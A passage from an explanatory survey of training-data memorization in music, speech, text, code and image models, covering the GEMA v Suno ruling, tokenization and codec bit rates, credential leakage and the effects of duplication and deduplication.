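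The six outputs copied compositions, with new and often simpler arrangements. The "Forever Young" output doubled the speed of the beat and left out the trumpet solo. The "Big in Japan" output kept only crude versions of the synthesizer parts. GEMA claimed rights in the compositions, not the original recordings. A test for matching audio tokens would probably have missed all six outputs.

The case doesn't give an extraction rate. GEMA entered 338 prompts for the six songs, from four for "Mambo No. 5" to 176 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". Suno normally makes two recordings per prompt, so there may have been more than 600 outputs. GEMA submitted only the most striking output for each song, though it said the others also infringed. The court considered one good match per song sufficient, because the question was whether the model contained the song, not how often the model reproduced it.

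Suno also argued that its model was too small to store even 1% of the training data. The court called this irrelevant, since GEMA had not claimed that the model stored everything.

#### Did the lyrics supply the copied music?

Suno's best argument was that GEMA had supplied much of the song by putting the lyrics in the prompt. According to Suno, the number of syllables in the lyrics and their pattern of stresses determine the rhythm and the shape of the melody. The similarities would then come from the prompt and from general musical patterns in the model, and would not show that the model had memorized the songs.

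The court accepted that lyrics influence phrasing. For example, a composer will usually put a stressed syllable on a strong beat. But it found that lyrics do not determine the pitches, chords, key or tempo, since different composers can set the same words to completely different music. It therefore treated the prompts as leaving the music open. It also noted that entering the same prompt repeatedly does not steer the model toward a particular melody.

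The court is convincing on melody and harmony, but its comparisons vary in strength. The words in the output are not evidence of memorization, because GEMA had typed them in. Matching rhythms are only weak evidence, for the reason Suno gave. The unusual final note in "Forever Young" is much stronger evidence, because nothing in the lyrics would lead to it.

"Rasputin" is the weakest of the six examples. The output's rhythm was identical to the original, but its chorus moved to a different key and matched only part of the original melody. The verse also resembles a traditional song, "Kâtibim", so the model could have learned a similar tune from other recordings. The court relied mainly on the output's reproduction of the original's unusual combination of a folk-like verse and a bluesy chorus.

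Choosing the best of many outputs also makes a close match more likely. This might explain a few similar phrases, but it is unlikely to explain an entire verse melody that differs by one note. To help settle the remaining doubts, a tester could give Suno the lyrics of songs released after its training ended, use the same number of attempts, and measure how close the best output came to each real melody. The judgment describes no such test, and the court refused Suno's request for an expert to examine whether the model had memorized the songs.

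#### The earlier case against OpenAI

The same court had ruled for GEMA in a case against OpenAI on 11 November 2025. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that the court found song lyrics in both OpenAI's models and their output. It also decided that the copyright exception for text and data mining did not cover these copies. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) notes that the OpenAI decision is under appeal.

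The Suno case is harder to judge than the OpenAI case because the disputed copy was the music, and the lyrics were part of the prompt. In the OpenAI case, the lyrics were the copied work, so a tester could compare them with the original word for word.

### Reducing copying in music models

Before training Stable Audio 3, its developers used an audio classifier to find music in a collection of freely licensed sounds, according to Modrzejewski and colleagues. A content-detection company then checked those recordings, and the developers removed the ones it identified as copyrighted. This prevents the model from memorizing the removed recordings, but not the ones that remain.

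Another method, beat-synchronous mixup, blends pieces of music in the training data with their beats aligned, so the model trains less often on a recording by itself. Blending may not be enough when a model trains on the same material many times. TANGO's training also mixed pairs of sounds, but the version trained on 1,000 clips still copied those clips in over 90% of its outputs. The clips were everyday sounds, not music, so beat-aligned mixing might work better.

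Anti-memorization guidance steers a model's output away from training examples during generation. Modrzejewski and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces copying in an open audio model. Like similar methods for images, it leaves the memorized material in the weights.

Suno told the court that it had added filters to block copyrighted lyrics in prompts, while GEMA said the filters were not in place when it sued. Such filters are incomplete because different words that sound like the lyrics can also cue a memorized song.

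### Speech models

The two main kinds of speech model can copy different things from their training data. A recognition model turns recordings into text, so it could leak words spoken in a training recording, but it cannot reproduce the speaker's voice. A synthesis model turns text into speech, so it could reproduce a voice or even a particular recording.

#### Sped-up canaries in speech recognition

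It is hard to tell whether a recognition model has memorized a recording, because a good model should transcribe clear speech correctly whether or not it has heard it before. Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023) solve this problem in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* ("ASR" stands for automatic speech recognition). They use canaries, artificial examples planted in the training data, and make them too fast to understand:

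1. They generate recordings of random text, so the model cannot guess the next word from the previous ones.
2. They speed up the recordings until a model can no longer transcribe them by ordinary recognition.
3. They add some of the recordings to the training data, with the correct text, and keep others out.
4. They compare how accurately the trained model transcribes the two groups.

If the model accurately transcribes the training canaries but not the unseen ones, it must have memorized the link between the training sounds and their text. The unseen canaries serve as a baseline, which most music audits lack. The researchers used this test to find memorization in state-of-the-art recognition models.

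They also tried to prevent memorization with gradient clipping, which limits how much the training data can change the weights in a single step. Clipping each example's gradient separately reduced memorization of canaries that appeared up to 16 times. Clipping the average gradient of all the examples on one processor also protected the canaries, with little effect on the model's accuracy. This version takes less compute than clipping each example, and little more than training without clipping.

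The test measures memorization but does not extract an unknown recording. The tester already has the canary and plays all of it to the model, which returns the matching text. An outsider trying to learn what someone said in a training recording would not have that recording to play. Sped-up random speech is also unlike ordinary speech, so the results do not show how often a model memorizes real conversations.

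#### Membership tests

To run a membership test on a speech synthesis model, a tester might give it a recording's transcript and measure how well its predictions fit the real audio, then do the same with similar recordings that were not in its training data. If the fit is unusually good for the first recording compared with the others, that suggests the model was trained on it.

Tests can also check whether a speaker's voice, rather than a particular recording, was in the training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2022), Tseng, Kao and Lee ran both kinds of test on models that convert speech into numerical representations for other programs to use. They could often identify both the recordings and the speakers in the training data.

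These results matter for privacy. If a model was trained on recordings from a clinic, for example, learning that someone's voice was in the data could reveal that the person was a patient. But neither test makes the model reproduce what the person said. A speaker test can also succeed because the model learned the general character of a voice from many recordings, without memorizing any one recording.

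A convincing imitation of a voice does not show that a speech synthesis model memorized a recording, because many of these models can imitate a new voice from a short sample. To demonstrate extraction, a tester would need to get the model to produce a specific training recording, or a close copy, without supplying that recording. The copy would also have to match details that the text and any voice sample did not provide, such as the original pauses, intonation and background noise.

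## How tokenization changes what is memorized

The number of tokens in a training example depends on the tokenizer or codec. A short sentence might be 12 tokens with one tokenizer and 60 with another, and ten seconds of music can be 400 tokens or 16,000. The token count affects how easily a model memorizes the example and whether a test detects a copy in the model's output.

### Byte-pair encoding

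Most language models since GPT-2 have split text into tokens with byte-pair encoding (BPE), according to *Understanding Secret Leakage Risks in Code LLMs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Before training the model, the developer runs BPE on a sample of text. BPE starts with single characters or bytes as tokens, then repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighboring tokens into a new token, for a set number of merges.

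For example, suppose the sample contains only the words "banana" and "bandana":

| Merge | Pair | "banana" | "bandana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | b a n a n a | b a n d a n a |
| 1 | a + n (four times) | b an an a | b an d an a |
| 2 | b + an (twice) | ban an a | ban d an a |
| 3 | an + a (twice) | ban ana | ban d ana |

At the second merge, "an + a" and "b + an" are equally common, so the program takes the pair that comes first. Three merges reduce the two words from 13 tokens to five, while the vocabulary grows from four tokens to seven.

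The tokenizer then applies the same merges to any new text. The word "nab" uses the same letters but contains none of the merged pairs, so it stays as three single letters. In the same way, a real tokenizer turns common words into one or two tokens and leaves unusual strings in small pieces.

Longer tokens don't in themselves make a text more likely. If a model gives "ban" a probability of 1/8 and then "ana" a probability of 1/4, the probability of "banana" is 1/32. A model that generates one letter at a time could give the word the same probability over six steps. If vocabulary size affects memorization, it must do so by changing how the model learns.

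### Larger vocabularies and memorization

Kharitonov, Baroni and Hupkes (2021) tested this in *How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers*. They trained small models on the same data with different BPE vocabularies and measured memorization in three ways:

- **Random labels:** They gave 367,388 pairs of sentences a random label of −1 or +1. No pattern connects the sentences to the labels, so a model can beat chance only by memorizing. When the vocabulary grew from 611 to 18,336 tokens, a one-layer model went from about 87% correct to over 98%. Two larger models went from 94% and 97% to 100%.
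- **Membership inference:** They trained models on half of the sentence pairs, this time with the true labels. The larger the vocabulary, the easier it was to tell these pairs from the unseen half.
- **Reproducing answers:** They trained language models on 14 million questions with answers, then prompted them with 4 million of the questions. Models with larger vocabularies reproduced the exact answer more often.

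A larger vocabulary also adds weights to a model, because the model stores a list of numbers for every token. The effect remained when the experiments were repeated with the number of weights held roughly constant.

BPE compresses text, enlarges the vocabulary and shortens the sequences, and any of these could make memorization easier. To test compression, the researchers used random strings of zeros and ones, which have no redundancy for BPE to remove. Larger BPE vocabularies still made memorization easier. To test vocabulary size, they randomly replaced each occurrence of a token such as "cat" with "cat1" or "cat2", which roughly doubled the vocabulary but left the sequences just as long. Accuracy fell sharply at first and recovered only with much larger vocabularies. That left shorter sequences as the likely cause. The researchers conjecture that shorter sequences are easier to memorize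 because the model has fewer positions to connect.

Randomly splitting "cat" into two versions doesn't fully rule out vocabulary size as an explanation. The model sees each version half as often and must also learn that the difference is meaningless, which could hide a real benefit of a larger vocabulary. In the test with questions, an answer made of fewer tokens gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake, so some of the improvement may be in extraction rather than memorization. The random-label test avoids this second problem because the model always outputs a single label.

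The evidence that vocabulary size affects memorization is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it does. The experiment used small models that saw the same examples 70 to 500 times and had vocabularies of at most about 21,000 tokens. Some current models have vocabularies of over 130,000 tokens, and we can't tell from the experiment how large the effect is for them.

### Codes for images and sound

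Joining BPE tokens gives back the exact text, but codes for images and sound only approximate the original. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the open Swiss model Apertus 1.5, describes a simple system. Its image tokenizer replaces each block of 16 × 16 pixels with one of 131,072 codes, so a picture of 512 × 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. An older tokenizer from the same family uses blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and needs 4,096 tokens for the same picture. For sound, the codec produces 40 codes a second, each from a table of 4,096 entries.

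Apertus 1.5 takes images and sound as input but outputs only text. Early in training, it also learned to predict image and audio codes, so its weights may encode some of the pictures and recordings. The released version cannot output those codes, so it cannot play back any recording it may have memorized.

#### Stacked codebooks

A single code for each moment of sound leaves out much of the detail, so many music codecs, including MusicGen's, use several tables of codes, called codebooks, in sequence. Each codebook corrects the error left by the ones before it.

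Suppose a codec has to store the number 0.68. Its first codebook contains 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The nearest entry is 0.75, which leaves an error of −0.07. The second codebook contains −0.09, −0.03, 0.03 and 0.09, and the entry nearest to that error is −0.09. The decoder adds 0.75 and −0.09 to get 0.66, which reduces the error to 0.02. A real codec does this with a long list of numbers for each frame of sound.

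*Live Music Models* (Lyria Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes SpectroStream, a codec with 64 stacked codebooks of 1,024 entries each. It divides sound into 25 frames a second, so each second takes 1,600 tokens. The team's open music model, Magenta RealTime, generates only the first 16 codes of each frame to save time. When it continues a recording, it receives only the first four codes of each frame from the last ten seconds. A prefix test would therefore give this model a coarse version of the original, whereas a text model receives its prefix exactly.

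#### The same sound with different codes

In *LLM-Codec*, Chung, Chen and Lee (2026) illustrate a further difficulty with an invented example. A person says "hello" twice with slightly different pitch, length and breath. The codec encodes the first as 1042, 3891, 2847 and 1923, and the second as 1042, 3892, 2851 and 1919. The codec has to preserve those differences, but as a result a language model has to learn two sequences for one word. Two performances of a song may therefore reinforce each other less during training than two copies of a paragraph, which have the same tokens.

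Even a single recording can have more than one set of codes. *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens* (2024) compares the codes for a piece of audio by itself with the codes for the same piece inside a longer recording. They differ significantly because the encoder also takes in the surrounding sound. A tester who cuts a clip out of a song and encodes it separately may therefore look for tokens that were not in the training data.

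Software settings can cause the same problem for images. Xu and colleagues found that a less precise number format would have changed 7% of their image codes. If such changes were independent of one another, the chance that 50 codes in a row would all stay the same is

0.93⁵⁰ ≈ 0.027

or less than 3%. An exact test with the wrong settings would then reject almost every perfect copy. A copied picture can also match the original closely in pixels but not in tokens.

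### Ten seconds of sound in bits

Token counts are hard to compare across media because one token may choose among a thousand codes and another among a hundred thousand. Bits put them on one scale. A choice among 4,096 equally likely codes takes 12 bits, since 2¹² = 4,096. The most information a sequence can hold is

maximum bits = number of tokens × log₂(number of possible codes)

| Material | Tokens | Possible codes per token | Maximum bits |
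|---|---|---|---|
| 50 text tokens, Apertus vocabulary | 50 | 131,072 | 850 |
| 512 × 512 picture, Apertus | 1,024 | 131,072 | 17,408 |
| Ten seconds of sound, Apertus | 400 | 4,096 | 4,800 |
| Ten seconds, MusicGen | 2,000 | 2,048 | 22,000 |
| Ten seconds, Magenta RealTime | 4,000 | 1,024 | 40,000 |
| Ten seconds, full SpectroStream | 16,000 | 1,024 | 160,000 |

Ten seconds of audio can hold 188 times as much information as the 50-token suffix in a typical text memorization test when encoded with SpectroStream, but only about six times as much with the Apertus codec. Much of the apparent difference between text and audio therefore depends on how much detail the codec keeps.

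#### Capacity and unpredictability

These are upper limits, which a sequence reaches only if every code is equally likely and independent of the others. Ten seconds of silence also fill 16,000 SpectroStream tokens, but a model can predict nearly all of them after the first few. Many of the MusicLM matches come from repetitive sequences, which are also easy to predict.

The number of bits that a model actually needs for a sequence depends on the probability P it gives that sequence:

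bits needed = −log₂ P

In the book tests by Cooper and colleagues, the most likely 50-token passage in each unseen control book had a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. That corresponds to 70 to 90 bits, about a tenth of the 850-bit maximum. Most passages take more bits, because these were the most predictable in their books.

Two codecs with the same maximum can also differ greatly in how predictable their tokens are. Chung and colleagues took a speech codec with 20,480 codes, at 50 codes a second, and retrained it to make its tokens more predictable without changing either number. They then trained a language model on each version's tokens and tested it on pairs of recordings, one normal and one in which something changed partway through, such as the speaker or the background noise. With the original codec, the model gave the normal recording a higher probability in 49.4% of pairs, no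 better than chance. With the retrained codec, it did so in 61.6%, and speech quality was also slightly better.

#### Is there less room for music?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measure memorization itself in bits in *How much do language models memorize?* They compare the trained model with a reference model that captures general patterns in the data:

memorized bits = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models

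The second figure is calculated with whichever model, trained or reference, gives the example a higher probability. If the reference model can already predict the example, the trained model's ability to predict it does not count as memorization.

Researchers measured how much a model can memorize by training small GPT-style models on random sequences, which have no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information. Once the training set was large enough, the total amount memorized stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights increased this capacity by less than 10% on average.

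At 3.6 bits per weight, Magenta RealTime's 760 million weights could hold about 2.7 billion bits. Its training set of about 190,000 hours of music comes to at most 2.7 trillion bits at the rate the model generates. The model therefore has room for about 0.1% of that maximum, or 190 hours. This estimate is rough because the 3.6-bit figure comes from much smaller models with a different design, and real music needs fewer bits than the maximum.

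Suno made a similar argument in court, saying its model could not store even 1% of its training data. That may well be true, but 190 hours is still enough for 3,800 three-minute songs.

Limited capacity also doesn't explain why text models seem to copy more. A text model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the scale of Llama 3.1 70B, could also store only about 0.1% of the maximum information its training tokens could carry, yet Llama memorized nearly all of some books. Music models could still be at a disadvantage if storing music takes a larger share of that maximum than storing text does, but codec bit rates alone can't show this.

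### Credentials and entropy

Code models sometimes reproduce passwords and access keys that programmers left in public code. Chen and colleagues argue that tokenization makes many of these credentials easy to memorize, even though a random string needs more bits than an ordinary phrase of the same length and so would seem harder to memorize.

Their argument uses entropy, which measures how evenly a set of texts uses its tokens:

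H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of all tokens in the set that are token x. Entropy is highest when every token is equally common. The researchers sampled 240,000 sequences from the training data of OLMo-1B, an open language model, and found 847 that the model reproduced perfectly. They labeled 102 of these as random-looking credentials.

The credentials had higher entropy per character than the other sequences in the sample (6.086 bits against 4.744) but lower entropy per token (8.084 bits against 11.175). The researchers attribute this to BPE, which learned its merges from ordinary text and code. It breaks credentials into mostly single-character pieces, so a small number of tokens appear repeatedly.

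Chen and colleagues connect this with memorization by relying on *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), written by an overlapping group of researchers. It reports a linear relation between the entropy of sets of training sequences and how well models memorize them. Lower token entropy goes with more memorization, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the credentials are easier to memorize than ordinary text.

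#### Why the entropy figures mislead

The highest possible entropy of a set is log₂ of the number of distinct tokens in it. Normalized entropy divides the measured entropy by this maximum. The study's figures give these results:

| Set | Distinct tokens | Highest possible entropy | Measured entropy | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | 1,047 | 10.03 | 8.084 | 0.806 |
| All other sequences | 47,945 | 15.55 | 11.175 | 0.719 |
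| Other sequences reproduced perfectly | 2,897 | 11.50 | 7.329 | 0.637 |

The 102 credentials contain only 1,047 distinct tokens, which limits their entropy to 10.03 bits, so they could not have reached 11.175 bits however random they were. They have so few distinct tokens partly because there are so few credentials. A fairer test would draw many sets of 102 ordinary sequences of similar length and measure the entropy of each set.

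The credentials are closer to their maximum randomness than the other sequences are. They also have higher token entropy, by both measures, than the other sequences the model reproduced perfectly, so low entropy doesn't distinguish them from the rest of what it memorized.

In a second version of the relation that Huang and colleagues found, higher normalized entropy is associated with more memorization. This version also predicts that credentials are easy to memorize, but because they use their tokens more evenly. That is nearly the opposite of the original explanation. Both versions describe sets of sequences, so neither can predict whether a model will memorize a particular key.

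The 102 credentials are also a biased sample, because they all came from sequences that the model had already reproduced, and nobody counted the credentials it failed to reproduce. Credentials were 12% of the perfect matches and probably a much smaller share of the whole sample, so the model may well memorize them unusually often. But some could have appeared many times in the training data, which would be a simpler explanation.

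Tokenization cannot make a credential easier to guess. A GitHub access key, for instance, contains 36 random characters from a set of 62, which is about 214 bits of randomness however the tokenizer divides them. A model that reproduces a real key has almost certainly memorized it.

Chen and colleagues also predict that larger vocabularies will increase the risk. They built three new tokenizers with about 39,000 to 94,000 tokens, and the ratio of credential entropy to ordinary entropy fell only from 0.759 to 0.746. They did not train models with these tokenizers to see whether memorization changed. The experiments by Kharitonov and colleagues are better evidence on vocabulary size, but their conjecture about length suggests that credentials should be harder to memorize, because BPE leaves credentials in small pieces that take more tokens than ordinary text of the same length.

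#### Random strings under controlled conditions

Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) varied entropy directly in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*. They trained language models repeatedly on a single random string of 1,024 letters, with one token per letter. Each string used two, four, seven, 13 or all 26 letters of the alphabet.

During training, a model first learned which letters the string contained, and its accuracy leveled off at the rate expected from guessing among them, 50% for two letters and about 4% for 26. It began to memorize the order of the letters only after that. Guessing gave higher accuracy on strings with fewer different letters, but the models memorized strings with more different letters faster and finished them first. After 100 repetitions, Pythia 1B and the larger Phi 2.7B had still not completely memorized the strings made from two or four different letters.

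The researchers then used all 26 letters in every string and lowered the entropy by making "a" more common. The results were the same, so entropy seems to matter more than the number of letters. The pattern also held when they placed random strings among ordinary text, although memorization was slower.

One possible reason is that a few letters of a high-entropy string are enough to identify a position. An alphabet of 26 letters allows 17,576 three-letter sequences, so most of those in a 1,024-letter string appear only once. With a two-letter alphabet, only eight are possible and each appears about 128 times, so identifying a position takes a much longer prefix. This is probably not the whole explanation, because making short prefixes more informative did not by itself make strings easier to memorize.

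Speicher and colleagues conclude that the hardest keys to guess may be the most likely to be memorized. They agree with Chen and colleagues about the risk but attribute it to high entropy. Their evidence is stronger because they varied entropy while holding length constant, but they did not compare credentials with ordinary prose, which a model can partly predict from its earlier training. Real credentials also break into tokens of different lengths, while the experiment used single letters.

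The results are also relevant to sound because they show that a model can memorize a long sequence of unpredictable tokens. A random string of 1,024 letters from the full alphabet holds about 4,800 bits, the same as the maximum for ten seconds of sound in Apertus. Pythia 1B could predict 99% of such a string after 29 repetitions, or after eight if it had already been trained on 15 other strings. But ten seconds of full SpectroStream audio can hold 33 times as much information, and longer strings of independent random letters were harder to memorize.

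## How repetition in the training data differs by medium

Pythia 1B needed 29 repetitions to memorize a random string of 1,024 letters almost completely. Most passages in a training set appear far less often than that, but some appear thousands of times. Websites copy the same software licenses and famous quotations, and online shops use the same photograph for many products. If text repeats more than images or music do, text models might reproduce more of their training data for that reason alone.

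### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

An exact duplicate is identical to another training example, a near-duplicate differs from it slightly, and a semantic duplicate has the same content in a different form.

| Medium | Exact duplicate | Near-duplicate | Semantic duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The same Bible verse quoted on two websites | The verse with different punctuation | Another translation of the verse |
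| Code | A license or file that a fork (a separate copy of a project) leaves unchanged | A forked file with a renamed variable | Different code that does the same job |
| Images | The same stock photograph on two websites | The photograph at a smaller size | Another photograph of the same scene |
| Music | The same recording on two albums | A remastered reissue | A cover version |

In music, what counts as a duplicate depends on whether the concern is a copied recording or a copied composition. *Beyond File-Level Splits* (2026) describes this problem for music stored as notes. Comparing files finds identical copies, and comparing notes finds the same music in another file format, but neither method reliably finds a new performance or arrangement of the same piece. The Aria-MIDI dataset instead uses composer names and opus numbers, which works only when those labels exist and are consistent.

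For text, programs usually find near-duplicates by comparing short runs of words. Bore, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *FOLD*, describe the standard measure, Jaccard similarity:

similarity = runs that appear in both documents / runs that appear in either

For example, "The court will hear the case on Monday" contains six runs of three words. Changing "Monday" to "Tuesday" alters one run, so the two versions share five of their seven distinct runs, a similarity of 0.71. Changing "hear" to "take" instead alters three runs, and the similarity falls to 0.33. With a threshold of 0.7, only the version with "Tuesday" counts as a near-duplicate of the original.

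Comparing every pair of documents this way takes too long for a large collection. On three million web pages, it took five days. A faster method, which first groups pages that are likely to match, took two hours and found 92% of the near-duplicates. A developer who used it would leave the other 8% in the training data.

### How repetition affects text

Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models on passages that appeared between two and about 900 times in the Pile, their training data. The share that a model could complete rose with the logarithm of the number of copies:

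extractable share ≈ a + b × log(copies)

Here a and b are constants for a given model and test. Going from 10 copies to 20 therefore adds about as many percentage points as going from 100 to 200. With 150 tokens of context, GPT-Neo 2.7B reproduced 53.6% of the passages that appeared 100 times. The predictability of the text explains little of this, because on the full test set a GPT-2 model that had not trained on the Pile completed about 6% of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

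Text that people copy often may also be easier to memorize for other reasons. To rule this out, Huang, Yang and Potts inserted new passages into the training data of partly trained Pythia models (*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, 2024). After a single exposure, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce only about 12 tokens of a passage on average, even at its best. It did worse when each training step included more examples, and Pythia's original training used many more examples per step than this test.

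The same researchers looked at passages that the model reproduced even though they seemed very rare in the training data. About half followed a template, and the prompt supplied the parts that varied. Another fifth were versions of more common text that the count had missed because their spacing, punctuation or wording differed. Models that seem to memorize a passage after one exposure have therefore often seen something very similar before.

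In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) found that most of the passages Pythia models memorized had at least six duplicates in the training data. The prose was mainly website boilerplate, religious texts and legal language, including software licenses, and the code was mostly standard web-page code. Passages that had fewer duplicates and didn't follow a simple pattern made up 4.5% of what the smallest model memorized and 11.3% of what the largest did, so memorization in larger models depends somewhat less on repetition.

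### Why removing duplicates stops helping

Deduplication, which means removing duplicates from the data before training, reduces memorization. According to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), models trained on the original data generated ten times as many memorized tokens as models trained on deduplicated data.

How much deduplication reduces memorization depends on how often a passage appeared in the original data. Carlini and colleagues compared three models with 1.5 billion parameters. One was trained on C4, a collection of English web pages, another on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and the third on C4 without repeated strings of 50 tokens. Among passages that appeared fewer than 35 times in the original collection, the model trained on all of C4 memorized 3.6% and the one trained without repeated strings memorized 1.2%. Deduplication helped for passages with up to about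 100 copies, but not for those with more.

Carlini and colleagues suggest that the cleaning missed some copies, because no practical method catches every near-duplicate. These copies could explain the result if a model can learn a passage from slightly different versions of it.

#### Mosaic memory

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) generated 100 passages of 100 tokens each and put ten versions of each passage into a public-domain book. One version was the original, and the other nine had some tokens replaced. They then trained CroissantLLM, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, for one pass over the 100 books.

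The researchers used membership inference to measure how well the model had memorized the original passages. Their score, AUC, is the probability that the test ranks a passage from the training data above an unseen one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Versions in the training data | AUC |
|---|---|
| The original once | 0.59 |
| The original and nine versions with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| The original and nine versions with four tokens replaced | 0.87 |
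| The original ten times | 0.90 |

Adding nine exact copies raised the membership inference score by 0.31, and adding nine copies with four changes raised it by 0.28, about 90% as much. The model apparently combined the overlapping parts of different versions, which the researchers call mosaic memory. The score doesn't show that anyone could extract the passages.

Many developers remove only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. Four changes spread evenly through a passage were enough for a copy to escape removal. Such near-copies are also common in real data. Among the duplicated passages in the Pile, almost 30% had at least one near-copy with no more than four changes, and 10% had as many near-copies as exact ones. Studies that count only exact copies in the Pile therefore underestimate how often a model was trained on some passages.

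Very common passages may have far more near-duplicates. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026) describes later work by the same team, which found that sequences with 1,000 exact duplicates also had over 20,000 near-duplicates. Removing all but one of the exact copies would reduce the total by less than 5%. This could explain why deduplication had so little effect on the most repeated passages in C4, although the figures come from different data. Another possible reason is that some highly repeated passages in C4 are mostly blank space, which a model can predict without memorizing it.

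### How repetition affects images

Duplication is at least as obvious a problem in image data. Webster reports that almost a third of LAION-2B, the collection of two billion captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion, consists of near-duplicates. About 500 million of the images are exact file duplicates.

Stability AI removed duplicates before training Stable Diffusion 2. Webster searched for copies from both versions:

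| Type of copy | Stable Diffusion 1 | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The caption's own image | 71 | 4 |
| An image with a different caption | 37 | 0 |
| Template copy | 45 | 21 |

Copies of the caption's own image fell by 94%, while template copies fell by only 53%. (Webster writes that version 2 produced no exact copies, but this table lists four.) Template copies probably fell less because the deduplication program compared whole images. Shop photographs that differ only in the carpet may all stay in the training set, so the model still trains on the same room many times. Similarly, a text model can learn a passage from slightly different versions.

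However, besides deduplication, the two models differ in how they process short prompts, which Kim and No think explains much of the fall in exact copying. Webster also seems to have used version 1 to choose which captions to test, so the search could have missed images that only version 2 memorized.

Deduplication did not end copying. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a random sample of 100,000 user-written prompts. About 1.2% of the images had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to a training image. Some of these were false matches between simple textures, but the researchers searched only about 40% of the training data, so they may have missed other copies.

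#### A controlled experiment with repeated images

*From Modes to Memories*, published in September 2026, isolates the effect of repetition much better. The researchers trained an image model on all 50,000 tiny pictures in the CIFAR-10 collection, but repeated 64 of them. They divided the 64 into eight equal groups, whose pictures appeared 2, 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 times respectively.

Of 50,000 images the model generated, 16,605 (33%) were copies of one of the 64 repeated pictures, which made up about 20% of the enlarged training set. A public model with the same design, trained without the extra copies, matched its training pictures no more often than it matched unseen ones in up to 300,000 attempts.

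The model trained on repeated pictures still produced good new images the rest of the time. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) reports the same pattern in a model that memorized the duplicated part of CIFAR-10 but generated new images based on the rest. Good, varied output therefore doesn't rule out memorization.

*From Modes to Memories* also measured how strongly the model retained each picture. The test runs a picture through the denoising network repeatedly at a fixed noise setting and checks whether it stays nearly the same. A picture's critical scale is the highest noise setting at which it does. The median critical scale was 0.14 for pictures that appeared once in the training data, 1.04 for those that appeared eight times and 1.43 for those that appeared 800 times, so most of the increase came from the first eight copies.

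For an ideal model that has stored its entire training set, the critical scale is approximately

d / √(2 ln(N / m))

where d is the distance to the nearest different picture, N is the size of the training set and m is the number of copies. Doubling the distance doubles the critical scale. In a set of 10,000 pictures, increasing the number of copies from one to 32 raises it by only about a quarter. An unusual picture should therefore need fewer copies than a typical one.

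A second experiment supported this prediction. The researchers added pictures from other collections to 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and repeated each added picture up to 32 times. The model rarely generated an added picture unless the training data had about eight copies of it. However, the critical scale indicated that the model had memorized eight of 12 colored digits that appeared only once in the training data, even though none of the eight appeared in 100,000 generated images. These digits looked less like CIFAR-10 than the other added pictures did.

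### Repeated captions

Models are more likely to copy a repeated image when its caption also repeats. Somepalli and colleagues found about 50 groups of at least 250 nearly identical images in part of LAION-2B. Stable Diffusion 1.4 closely copied images from some of these groups, but only when the captions within the group were similar. Webster likewise found that images the model copied exactly were more likely than other highly duplicated images to have repeated captions.

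To separate the two causes, Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on small sets of images. In some runs, a repeated image always had the same caption. In others, its caption varied among 20 computer-generated descriptions. More repetition led to more copying when the caption was fixed, but to less when it varied.

The researchers compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one image from the model. If an image has 20 captions, the model links each one to the image less strongly than it would link a single caption. A caption shared by many different images does little to retrieve any one of them. The model copied less when the researchers labeled every image "An image" than when each image had its own description.

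An image model can copy its training images without repeated captions. The CIFAR-10 model had no captions, yet a third of its output copied the repeated images. Repeated captions matter more for a model like Stable Diffusion, where the caption is usually all that directs it toward a particular image.

### Does text simply repeat more?

Web text and image datasets both contain many near-duplicates, and the available counts don't show that text repeats much more. Bore and colleagues found that about 40% of a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, consisted of near-duplicates. Almost a third of the image dataset LAION-2B did too. The first figure comes from comparing runs of words and the second from comparing CLIP's numerical descriptions of images, so the gap may not be real. Many developers of text models remove duplicates before training, while Stable Diffusion 1 was trained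 on data that still contained them.

Models may still copy text more readily than images at the same level of repetition. GPT-Neo 2.7B reproduced over half of the passages with 100 copies, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 copied images from only some of the groups with at least 250 copies. The comparison is rough because GPT-Neo has about three times as many parameters and received 150 tokens of the original text, while Stable Diffusion received only a caption. However, the text test was much stricter than the image test because it required an exact match.

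Captioning may be one reason for this difference. A website that copies an article usually keeps the sentences in order, so the same prefix comes before the same suffix each time. A website that copies a photograph may write a new caption, so a repeated image often appears with a different text cue. Nobody has tested how much of the difference this explains.

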